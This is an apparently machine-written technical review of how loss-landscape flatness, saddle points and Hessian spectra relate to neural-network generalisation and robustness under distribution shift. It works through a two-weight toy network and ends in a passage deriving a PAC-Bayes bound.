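# Loss landscape geometry and the robustness of trained networks under distribution shift

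## The loss landscape and how its shape is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image encoded as a list of numbers, combines it with the weights over several stages, called layers, and produces an output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Training is the search for weights that give good outputs. To guide the search, engineers choose a loss, which measures how far the output on an example is from the right answer, and average it over the training set. For a fixed training set, this average depends only on the weights. If each possible setting of the weights is a location on a map, and the average loss is the height of the ground there, the resulting terrain is the loss landscape.

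Many researchers have believed that the shape of the loss landscape around a trained network predicts how the network will behave on unfamiliar data. On this view, a network in a wide, flat minimum should perform better than one in a narrow minimum. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the definition of flatness, and researchers use several.

Nearly all neural networks are trained by gradient descent. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases from its current value. The training program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the path downhill noisy.

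### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights, u and v. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, so its output is uv times the input. Suppose the training set holds a single example, with input 1 and right answer 1, and the loss is the squared error. Then

L(u, v) = (uv − 1)².

*On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) calls the function (uv − 1)² "the most simple neural network". Its slopes are 2v(uv − 1) for u and 2u(uv − 1) for v. At u = 2, v = 1, the loss is 1 and the slopes are 2 and 4. One step that subtracts a tenth of each slope leads to u = 1.8, v = 0.6, where the loss is 0.0064.

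Descent stalls at critical points, where all the slopes are zero. In this landscape, every point on the curve uv = 1 is a critical point. The loss there is zero, the lowest it can go, so these points are all minima. The only other critical point is the origin, u = v = 0, where the loss is 1. The loss falls if u and v increase together from there, and rises if they move by equal amounts in opposite directions. A critical point where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others is called a saddle point.

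The slopes are zero at both saddle points and minima, but curvature can be used to tell them apart. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives, which measure how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. For the two-weight loss, its diagonal entries are 2v² and 2u², and both remaining entries are 4uv − 2. These match the formula in *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) for any loss that depends on the product of two weights. Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are weights, along which the curvatures are its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that the ground curves up along its direction, a negative one means that it curves down, and zero means that it has no curvature to second order.

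At the origin the eigenvalues are +2 and −2. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves a similar result for larger linear networks. Under stated assumptions, the Hessian at a saddle point of a network with two layers of weights always has at least one negative eigenvalue, so there is always a direction in which the loss decreases.

At any minimum, where uv = 1, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2(u² + v²). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the valley floor, where u can grow and v shrink without changing their product. The other eigenvalue measures the steepness of the valley's sides. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that longer chains of single weights, whatever their length, also have exactly one non-zero eigenvalue at a global minimum.

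At the minimum u = v = 1, the larger eigenvalue is 4, while at the minimum u = 10, v = 0.1, it is 200.02. Both networks return their input unchanged, so they are the same function, and no one could tell them apart from their outputs alone. The flattest minima are u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, but *Product-Stability* (2026) points out that the curve of minima also contains points as sharp as one likes.

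### Four measures of sharpness

Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly, and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and notes that other works use the word differently. Four measures recur in the literature. In the table below, w stands for all the weights together, δ for a small change to them, and ρ for the size of that change, here 0.1.

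| Measure | Formula | At u = v = 1 | At u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | λmax(H) | 4 | 200.02 |
| Hessian trace | tr(H), the sum of all eigenvalues | 4 | 200.02 |
| Average rise under random weight noise | average of L(w + δ) − L(w), with each entry of δ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation ρ | 0.0201 | 1.0002 |
| Worst rise within a radius | maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ of length at most ρ | 0.0214 | 1.0004 |

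The last two columns are easy to check roughly by hand. Adding 0.1 to v at the flat minimum raises the output from 1 to 1.1, giving a loss of 0.01. The same change at the sharp minimum doubles the output, giving a loss of 1, the same as for a network that always outputs zero.

For a small radius the measures are closely related. Near a minimum, the average rise is about ρ²/2 times the trace and the worst rise is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue, relations that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, derive in a more general form. In the two-weight network only one eigenvalue differs from zero, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue coincide. A network with a million weights has a million eigenvalues, and then the two can part company. (The radii stop being comparable too, because noise of size ρ in each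 of a million weights adds up to a step about a thousand times longer than ρ.)

A claim that one network is flatter than another means little unless it names the measure, because different measures can rank the same minima differently. This happens even with two variables. Himmelblau's function, a standard two-variable test problem for optimisation methods, has four minima, all with value zero. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tabulates the curvature at each. One minimum has a trace of 108.0 and a largest eigenvalue of 82.3, while another has a trace of 145.4 and a largest eigenvalue of 80.6. The first is therefore flatter by trace and the second by largest eigenvalue. The same thing happens in products of weight matrices, which extend the product uv to many weights. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*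 (2025) finds that a scaled version of the trace and the largest eigenvalue identify different sets of minima as flat.

The Hessian also has limits as a measure of flatness. Josz gives the function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, whose minima fill the whole line x₂ = 0. The largest eigenvalue is 2 at every minimum, which makes them all equally flat by that measure, but the fourth-order term makes the function rise faster around minima farther from the origin. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, the Hessian may not exist at a minimum. Josz observes that there is no common definition of flatness and proposes one to cover such cases.

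All four measures have the defect shown in the two-weight example, since they give different values to weight settings that compute the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* turned this into a general objection. Adaptive sharpness scales each weight's perturbation by that weight's size, and it gives every minimum of the two-weight loss the same value.

### Why flatness might matter

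The original argument for flat minima was about overfitting, not distribution shift. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) proposed a training algorithm that looks for large connected regions of weight space with nearly constant error, and *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) gave the full argument. Each weight must be specified to many digits at a sharp minimum, because a small rounding error would spoil the network, while a few digits are enough at a flat one. A network at a flat minimum therefore has a short description, and by the principle of minimum description length, a formal version of Occam's razor, a model with a short description is less likely to have overfitted its training data.

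Their experiments were tiny by present standards. In one, ten networks learned to classify points in a plane from 200 noisy examples. After ordinary training, their error rates were 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the lowest rate the noise allowed, compared with at most 0.25 points after flat-minimum search. In a first attempt to predict the German stock index, flat-minimum search did only slightly better than weight decay, a simple penalty on large weights, with an average score of 43.62 against 43.49.

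Extending this to distribution shift relies on an intuitive picture. New data gives a new average loss and therefore a new landscape, presumably a somewhat deformed version of the old one, while the weights stay where training left them. If the landscape shifts slightly sideways, a network in a wide valley is still near the bottom, while one in a narrow valley is now halfway up the wall. Andriushchenko and colleagues state this idea for both ordinary test data and data from a different source.

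This picture depends on the deformation moving sharp valleys about as far as flat ones, as the two-weight network shows. If the right answer changes from 1 to 1.1, the new loss is (uv − 1.1)², which equals 0.01 at both of the old minima. The loss rises equally at both because the valley floor moves by about 0.07 near the flat minimum at u = v = 1 but by only 0.01 near the sharp one at u = 10, v = 0.1, which exactly offsets the steeper walls. Whether real shifts move sharp and flat valleys about equally far is an empirical question, and measuring sharpness on the training data cannot answer it.

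Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, show how the loss landscape changes with the amount of training data. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks sit at minima in the landscape of the 1% sample, but only the network trained on the full set sits at a minimum in the full set's landscape. They measured flatness by volume, the size of the region around each network where the loss stays below a threshold, which they estimated along 500 random directions. In the 1% sample's landscape, the network trained on that sample had by far the largest volume, but it did worst on new digits. This refutes the idea that the flattest minimum must be the best one. Because the better networks had seen more data, it leaves open whether flatness helps among networks trained on the same examples, and Fan and colleagues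 think it often does.

### Large batches and sharp minima

Most of the modern interest in the shape of the loss landscape goes back to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), published as a conference paper in 2017. Practitioners wanted large batches so that many processors could share the work of computing one gradient, but they had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images and speech, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They trained each network five times at each batch size, continuing until the loss stopped improving.

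Small-batch and large-batch training both reached high accuracy on the training data. On test data the large-batch networks were worse in every case, by as little as 0.2 percentage points (98.03% against 97.81% on MNIST) and as much as 5.3 (63.08% against 57.81% for a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes). Sharpness was measured as the largest rise in loss found when each weight w could move by up to ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.001, expressed as a percentage of one plus the original loss. This is a version of the worst-rise measure that searches a box instead of a ball. For the deep CIFAR-100 network, sharpness was 12.8 after small-batch training and 421.8 after large-batch training. For a similar network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the values were 8.7 and 925.3. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the space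 and stayed fairly flat elsewhere.

They attributed the difference in sharpness to noise. Small batches give rough estimates of the gradient, and the resulting noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not flat ones. They also claimed that sharp minima caused the poor test accuracy, but the evidence for this was weaker. When they added flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the images to the training data, the two deep image networks did at least as well with large batches as with small ones (90.26% against 89.82% on CIFAR-10). The sharpness of the large-batch minima fell only to 468.7 and 271.1, still more than twenty times the small-batch values in the original experiment. If sharp minima caused the poor accuracy, it is odd that the accuracy recovered while the minima stayed so sharp.

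*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) instead attributed the loss of accuracy to the small number of weight updates, since larger batches mean fewer steps per pass through the data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) summarizes this finding as showing that large batches have no inherent penalty, because enough additional updates can eliminate the difference in accuracy.

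Recent work supports the first half of the 2016 result, that larger batches lead to sharper minima, better than the second, that sharper minima generalize worse. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the largest eigenvalue settled at 190.8 with batches of 50 and 207.4 with batches of 1,000. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), using its own sharpness measure, reports that sharpness on MNIST rose 185-fold as the batch size grew from 32 to 512, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, batches of 128 gave both sharper minima and higher accuracy than batches of 32, perhaps because training with the smallest batches had not finished.

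*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) compared sharpness with the gap between training and test loss, both across batch sizes and at a fixed batch size. On a 20-layer image network, batches of 8,192 gave a larger top eigenvalue than batches of 32 (613 against 94) and a wider gap (0.399 against 0.229), which matches earlier findings. But among 20 networks trained with the same batch size and different random starting points, sharpness had no correlation with the gap. Those networks were nearly equally good, so there was little variation for sharpness to predict. Still, a correlation that appears only when a training setting is changed may be caused by that setting rather than by sharpness.

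### What flatness should predict

Three quantities are easily confused. In-distribution error is error on new data from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is error on data from a shifted source. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on training data and on test data. A small gap does not make a good network. A network that gets 20% of its training examples and 22% of its test examples wrong has a much smaller gap than one that gets 0% and 10% wrong, but the second is more accurate on test data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a line of work that uses the Hessian's eigenvalues as a proxy for the gap. Predicting the gap is a narrower goal than predicting error. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, the optimiser with the widest gap has a test error no higher than that of Adam,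 a popular variant of SGD.

To compare many networks at once, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A tau of +1 means that sharpness and error rank the networks in the same order, −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and values near 0 mean that sharpness doesn't help predict which network has the higher error.

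"Distribution shift" covers several different problems. One is image corruption. Test sets such as CIFAR-10-C add noise or compression artefacts to ordinary test photographs, or reduce their contrast, with five levels of severity for each corruption. The objects and correct labels stay the same. A new domain is a larger change. For example, a network trained on photographs may have to recognise drawings, or one trained on scans from some hospitals may have to read scans from another.

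A policy is a network that maps situations to actions, and its success is measured by its return, the total reward it collects. Its environment can shift after training. The physics may change, as when a robot that learned to walk in simulation has to carry a load or cross a slippery floor. The actions may also become noisy, so that a motor turns slightly further than the policy commanded. Unlike in photograph classification, an error in one step changes the situation in the next.

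Further fine-tuning differs from the other cases because it moves the weights and leaves the original landscape unchanged. It trains a finished network, such as a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, on new data. Sharpness should be most informative here, since it measures the effect of moving the weights and requires no assumption about how data changes the landscape. But fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions, and if the loss rises steeply in only a small part of the space, as Keskar and colleagues found, an average over random directions may badly underestimate the rise along the direction fine-tuning takes.

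## Saddle points and Hessian spectra observed in trained networks

The two-weight landscape has one saddle point and a curve of minima that is easy to sketch, but nobody can list all the critical points of a landscape with millions of weights. Researchers instead reason about what a typical critical point looks like, sample a few, and estimate the curvature at the points that training visits.

### Are most critical points saddles?

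People who trained networks used to worry mainly about poor local minima, where the loss is well above its lowest possible value. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are the greater obstacle. At a local minimum, the loss curves up in every direction. If the sign of each curvature were a coin flip, a critical point with 2 weights would be a minimum one time in four. With 100 weights, the chance would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

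The coin analogy is a simplification, because the eigenvalues of a Hessian are not independent and the odds of each sign change with the value of the function. The fuller argument starts from work in statistical physics on random functions of many variables. If we plot the function's value at each critical point against the point's index, the fraction of its eigenvalues that are negative, almost all the points fall near a single rising curve. Critical points with high values therefore have many directions of descent, while local minima, which have none, almost always lie close to the lowest value the function reaches.

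Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the prediction for random functions also holds for the training losses of small networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic and jumps to the point where the quadratic's slope is zero. This method suits the task because it lands on saddles as readily as on minima. On MNIST they ran 200 searches, half starting near weights visited during training and half at random weights. Training error rose with the fraction of negative Hessian eigenvalues at the critical points, as in random functions. Many eigenvalues were close to zero, a sign of plateaus where descent is slow.

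Their evidence that saddles slow real training is less direct. On a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. They then switched to their own method, which divides each part of the step by the absolute value of the curvature, and the error fell to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. A saddle would explain this, but so would a long, gently sloping valley, since the method takes larger steps wherever the curvature is small.

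In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) questioned the measurements of critical points, because Newton's method can settle where the slope is not zero. A one-variable version of their example is x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x. Its only critical point is at x = −3, but at x = √2 the slope dips to about 3.3 and rises again on either side, so a search that works by shrinking the slope can get stuck there. Frye and colleagues call such places gradient-flat.

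In 100 searches on a small autoencoder, 14% ended at likely critical points, 28% in gradient-flat regions, and the rest at points that were neither. The most gradient-flat point on each search gave much the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues reported in 2014, although most of these points were not critical. The likely critical points lay elsewhere, all with the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient they required, so it is unclear how many of their points were critical. This does not undermine the theoretical argument, but the best-known measurement supporting it may not be about saddle points. Frye and colleagues also cite proofs that poor local minima exist for almost all architectures, and they found one in a network trained on 50 randomly labelled images.

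### How training leaves a saddle

Near the origin of the two-weight landscape, a gradient step of size η multiplies the displacement along the diagonal u = v by 1 + 2η, and the displacement along u = −v by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, these factors are 1.2 and 0.8. Weights that start exactly on the line u = −v converge to the saddle, because the gradient never pushes them off the line. If a random nudge moves them a millionth of a unit along u = v, that displacement grows by 20% at every step, and at that rate it would reach 1 after about 76 steps.

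Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, studied gradient descent with a small random displacement added when the slope becomes very small. They proved that if the slope and the Hessian vary smoothly enough, the number of steps needed to escape saddle points grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. The starting points from which descent stays stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random displacement is very unlikely to land inside it. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, showed that descent without these displacements can take exponentially long to escape, even from fairly natural random starting points.

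Jin and colleagues' proof does not cover the batch noise of SGD. Their random displacement is equally likely to point in any direction, while batch noise could be weak in the direction that leads away from the saddle point. They cite a 2015 result for noise added at every step, but its bound on the number of steps grows at least as the fourth power of the number of weights, so it offers no practical guarantee for a network with a million weights. It is reasonable to think batch noise helps in the same way, but this extrapolates from the theorem.

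None of these results links saddles to behaviour under distribution shift. Dauphin and colleagues report training errors, Frye and colleagues report slopes and curvatures, and Jin and colleagues count steps. A test would need to compare errors on shifted data between networks with equal training loss, some stopped at saddles and others at minima. It would have to measure accuracy and not just stability, because a network can be stable but useless, like the two-weight network at its saddle, which outputs zero for every input.

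### Estimating a spectrum too large to write down

A Hessian's spectrum is the set of its eigenvalues. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian of 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each, so researchers never write it out. Instead, they compute its product with a chosen vector, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move slightly along that vector. This takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

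Multiplying a vector by the Hessian repeatedly reveals the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight network at u = 10, v = 0.1, the Hessian has rows (0.02, 2) and (2, 200). Multiplying the vector (1, 1) by it gives (2.02, 202), and multiplying again gives about (404.04, 40,404.04). The second multiplication increases both entries by a factor of 200.02, the largest eigenvalue. In a larger network, it takes more multiplications before the vector's component in the steepest direction outweighs the others.

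For the whole spectrum, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, adapted a known technique, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, to large networks:

1. Draw a random vector, multiply it by the Hessian again and again, and keep only the new direction that each product adds.
2. Write the Hessian in terms of those few directions. It becomes a small table, and an ordinary eigenvalue routine can handle it.
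3. Treat each eigenvalue of the small table as standing for a cluster of the Hessian's own. The random vector's overlap with it estimates what share of the spectrum lies in that cluster.
4. Average over several random vectors and blur the result into a smooth curve.

On a network of 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012. The area under each curve is 1.

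More products give finer detail. Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 per random vector, and one such run on an 18-layer image network took about half as long as training the network. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) uses 1,200. *WinQ* (2026) applies the technique to language models, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) applies it to an OpenAI language model with 120 billion weights, but with only 10 products.

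### The bulk and the outliers

The Hessian spectra of trained classifiers have a common shape. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) found that most eigenvalues lie in a bulk around zero, with a few large outliers. An earlier note, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), had linked the bulk to the architecture, as a sign of how over-parametrized the network is, and the outliers to the data. Vardan Papyan's *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern in much larger image networks and found roughly as many outliers as classes.

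The two-weight network shows where such eigenvalues come from. Its loss is the square of the error uv − 1, so its Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first depends on the slopes of the output and has rows (2v², 2uv) and (2uv, 2u²). The second is the curvature of the output multiplied by twice the error, and has zeros on the diagonal and 2(uv − 1) elsewhere. At a minimum the error is zero, so only the slope term remains, and it has a single non-zero eigenvalue. At the saddle the slope term is zero, and the error term has eigenvalues +2 and −2. The slope term never has negative eigenvalues, so the loss can curve downward only where some error remains.

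In real classifiers, *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* attributes the outliers to the slope term and most of the bulk to the error term. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) traces the outliers further, to the classes. A classifier gives each image a score for every class, and each score has its own slopes with respect to the weights. The outliers come from a regular structure in the averages of these slopes over groups of examples. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reviews reports of a bulk and outliers in other matrices, including those built from a network's internal features.

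An outlier direction is therefore, roughly, one in which a small change to the weights changes the scores of many images together. The largest eigenvalue, when used as a measure of sharpness, thus depends on the classes and images in the data used to compute it. Papyan computed spectra on both training images and ordinary test images, but we can't tell from either spectrum how the outliers change when drawings replace photographs.

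The bulk can contribute more to the trace than the outliers do, even though it doesn't affect the largest eigenvalue. Suppose a network has ten outliers of 20 each and a million bulk eigenvalues that average 0.001. The outliers add 200 to the trace and the bulk adds 1,000. Sagun and colleagues conclude, more radically, that with so many flat directions, the bottom of the landscape may consist of large connected regions, and that describing it as separate wide and narrow basins may be misleading.

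Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectrum through training. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within the first 1% of steps. Outlier eigenvalues appeared quickly, and the gradient concentrated along their eigenvectors, which slowed progress in other directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch, almost removed both effects. Two networks that differed only in how they calculated those statistics had almost the same largest eigenvalue and weights of the same scale, but trained at very different speeds. Since the largest eigenvalue did not predict training speed in this comparison, there is little reason to expect it to predict errors on unfamiliar data by itself.

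The 120-billion-weight model's spectrum contains very large negative eigenvalues, but these do not show that training ended at a saddle of the training loss. The spectrum describes the loss on WikiText-2, a public collection of Wikipedia articles, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained the model on. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* takes the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorised the WikiText-2 text and suggests a possible link to hallucination, but calls the plot "only indicative".

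### Why sharpness partly records the learning rate

The step size η, also called the learning rate, limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can stay in. Take a one-dimensional valley with loss ax²/2. Its slope is ax and its curvature is a, so one step moves x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

The distance from the bottom shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which means the curvature a must be below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step jumps across the valley and halves the distance. At 210, each step increases the distance by a tenth, so after 50 steps it has grown more than a hundredfold. In a quadratic with many dimensions, each eigenvector direction behaves like a separate valley, so descent is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η.

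Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks reach this limit during training. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, computing each gradient on all of them. With η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue rose until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge. The eigenvalue stayed at or slightly above 200, while the loss fluctuated over short stretches and fell over long ones. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

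In another run they trained with η = 2/200 until the largest eigenvalue levelled off, then cut η to 2/300. The eigenvalue immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new limit. In a larger image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. They do not know why the eigenvalue keeps rising when the step size allows it, and they explicitly claim no connection between it and generalisation.

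The two-weight network suggests why descent need not diverge. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − 4η²(uv − 1)². While the weights bounce across the valley, uv − 1 is not zero, so moderate bounces reduce the imbalance between u and v and move the network towards flatter minima. The bouncing dies out once the curvature is below 2/η. At u = 10, v = 0.1, the curvature is 200.02, so descent is stable only for η below about 0.01. A run with larger steps has to end at a flatter minimum elsewhere on the curve uv = 1. That minimum computes the same function, so its lower sharpness is a result of the step size and does not predict how the network will perform on new data.

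This toy model lacks the steady rise in sharpness seen in real networks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that sharpness often ends well below 2/η in simple problems such as matrix factorisation, but just below it in networks. They constructed a simple function that behaves like the networks and proved why it does so over a large local region.

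The limit is less exact in ordinary practice. Under SGD, the largest eigenvalue does not level off at a fixed value, though larger learning rates still lower it. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it typically drops near the end of training as the network becomes more confident. Still, when networks are trained or fine-tuned at different learning rates, differences in their sharpness partly reflect those rates.

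### Muon

The limit also depends on the optimiser. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, accumulates recent gradients for each layer's weight matrix into a momentum matrix, then evens out that matrix so that all its main directions get steps of similar size. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with Muon on a subset of CIFAR-10, again with full gradients. They measured effective sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling it as the optimiser rescales the gradient. With momentum μ, the expected limit is (2 + 2μ)/η, or 3.8/η at their μ of 0.9. With Adam, effective sharpness stayed around its limit, but with Muon it exceeded the limit without training diverging. They suspect that Muon's updates line up poorly with the sharpest directions, so that the largest eigenvalue overstates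 the risk of divergence, but they did not test this.

In a second experiment, they compared sharpness with the generalisation gap. They tuned each combination of optimiser and learning-rate schedule for accuracy, then used each to train an image network on CIFAR-10 in 64 runs. The averages for one version of Muon, SGD and Adam were as follows.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Validation accuracy | Gap | Largest eigenvalue | Adaptive sharpness |
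|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | fixed | 0.90 | 0.07 | 69 | 0.0082 |
| SGD | fixed | 0.80 | 0.07 | 62 | 0.0206 |
| Adam | fixed | 0.87 | 0.04 | 134 | 0.0193 |
| Muon | decaying | 0.94 | 0.06 | 45 | 0.0071 |
| SGD | decaying | 0.92 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.0032 |
| Adam | decaying | 0.92 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.0056 |

At a fixed learning rate, runs with higher adaptive sharpness tended to have wider gaps, and the linear correlations within individual optimisers ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. Čović and colleagues take this as support for the flat-minima hypothesis. But the correlation did not appear with a decaying learning rate, which produced better networks for every optimiser.

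Comparisons between optimisers fit the hypothesis less well. With decaying learning rates, Adam's largest Hessian eigenvalue was 35 times SGD's at the same accuracy, and Muon had the highest accuracy but more than twice SGD's adaptive sharpness. At a fixed learning rate, Adam had the narrowest gap but more than twice Muon's adaptive sharpness. Weight rescaling cannot explain the mismatches in adaptive sharpness. The experiment used ordinary validation images, so it did not test behaviour on shifted data.

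### When the curvature vanishes

The Hessian leaves out higher-order terms, which matter most in the bulk of the spectrum, where eigenvalues are near zero. For example, the loss w² stays below 0.0001 while w is between −0.01 and 0.01, and the loss w⁴ stays below 0.0001 while w is between −0.1 and 0.1. A loss that does not depend on w never rises, however far w moves. At w = 0, the Hessian is 2 for w² but 0 for both w⁴ and the constant loss, so it does not distinguish a loss that eventually rises from one that never does.

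Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses volume to measure how degenerate a minimum is. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weights near a minimum where the loss is within ε of its value at the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases, and λ is called the local learning coefficient. For example, if ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the width of this region falls a hundredfold for the one-weight loss w² and tenfold for w⁴, so their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate minimum, and the theory treats such a network as simpler.

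Unlike sharpness, the coefficient increases by 1/2 for each direction with ordinary quadratic curvature, however steep that direction is. Every minimum of the two-weight loss therefore has a coefficient of 1/2, including u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1. Ignoring steepness removes the ambiguity that makes sharpness hard to interpret, but it also discards information about how much a small perturbation of a given size raises the loss. Fan and colleagues' volume, taken at one fixed threshold, keeps that information.

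Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. In place of the loss they use regret, the best achievable average return minus the policy's own, which gives a reward surface turned upside down. They prove results for an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes it favours the region of weights with the smallest value of

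n × regret + λ log n.

Early on, a simple policy with high regret can beat a complex one with low regret. In a hypothetical example where the simple policy's coefficient is 100 lower and its regret is 0.1 higher, the learner switches to the complex policy after about 9,100 episodes.

Their experiment used a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse's behaviour changed in stages during training. It first moved up or left at random, then in many runs headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. To estimate λ, they sampled weights around the trained ones and measured how much the regret rose on average. The estimates over 25 policies averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329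 in the third, so λ rose as regret fell. During the last stage, the estimate declined gradually although the behaviour barely changed.

The match with the theory is qualitative. The proofs require that no possible episode exceeds the optimal return, which is true in this grid but can fail where chance affects outcomes. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how gradient-based training relates to their Bayesian learner.

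The corner-seeking policy is nonetheless a clear case of failure under distribution shift, since it performs perfectly when the cheese is in the corner but often misses it elsewhere. It also has the lower coefficient, so in this sense of flatness the flatter policy is less robust. In the main setting it also has higher regret, and enough training replaces it. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, both policies earn the full return and only their coefficients differ. If the coefficients keep the same order in that setting, the formula would favour the corner-seeking policy however long training lasted. Earlier work cited by Elliott and colleagues found that networks trained this way learn to go to the corner and keep going there after the cheese has moved.

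## What theory proves about flat minima and ordinary generalisation

The corner-seeking mouse fails because its test environment differs from its training environment. Most theorems about flat minima cover an easier case, in which test examples come from the same source as the training examples. They give an upper bound on how far a network's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training set.

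### From noise tolerance to a bound

The best-known route is PAC-Bayes, a family of theorems that takes its name from "probably approximately correct" learning. It turns Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea, that the weights at a flat minimum need few digits, into a guarantee:

1. Before looking at the training data, choose reference weights w₀, such as the random weights at the start of training, and a noise level σ. Normal noise of standard deviation σ around w₀, in every weight, gives a distribution over networks, the prior.
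2. Train the network. The same noise around the trained weights w gives a second distribution, the posterior.
3. Measure how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the posterior average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. At the point w + δ this logarithm is (‖w + δ − w₀‖² − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²). Expanding the square leaves ‖w − w₀‖² plus a term that averages to zero over the noise, so the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).
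4. Put this into the theorem. With probability at least 95% over the draw of n training examples,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[ (‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(40√n)) / (2n) ],

where both errors are averages over the noise.

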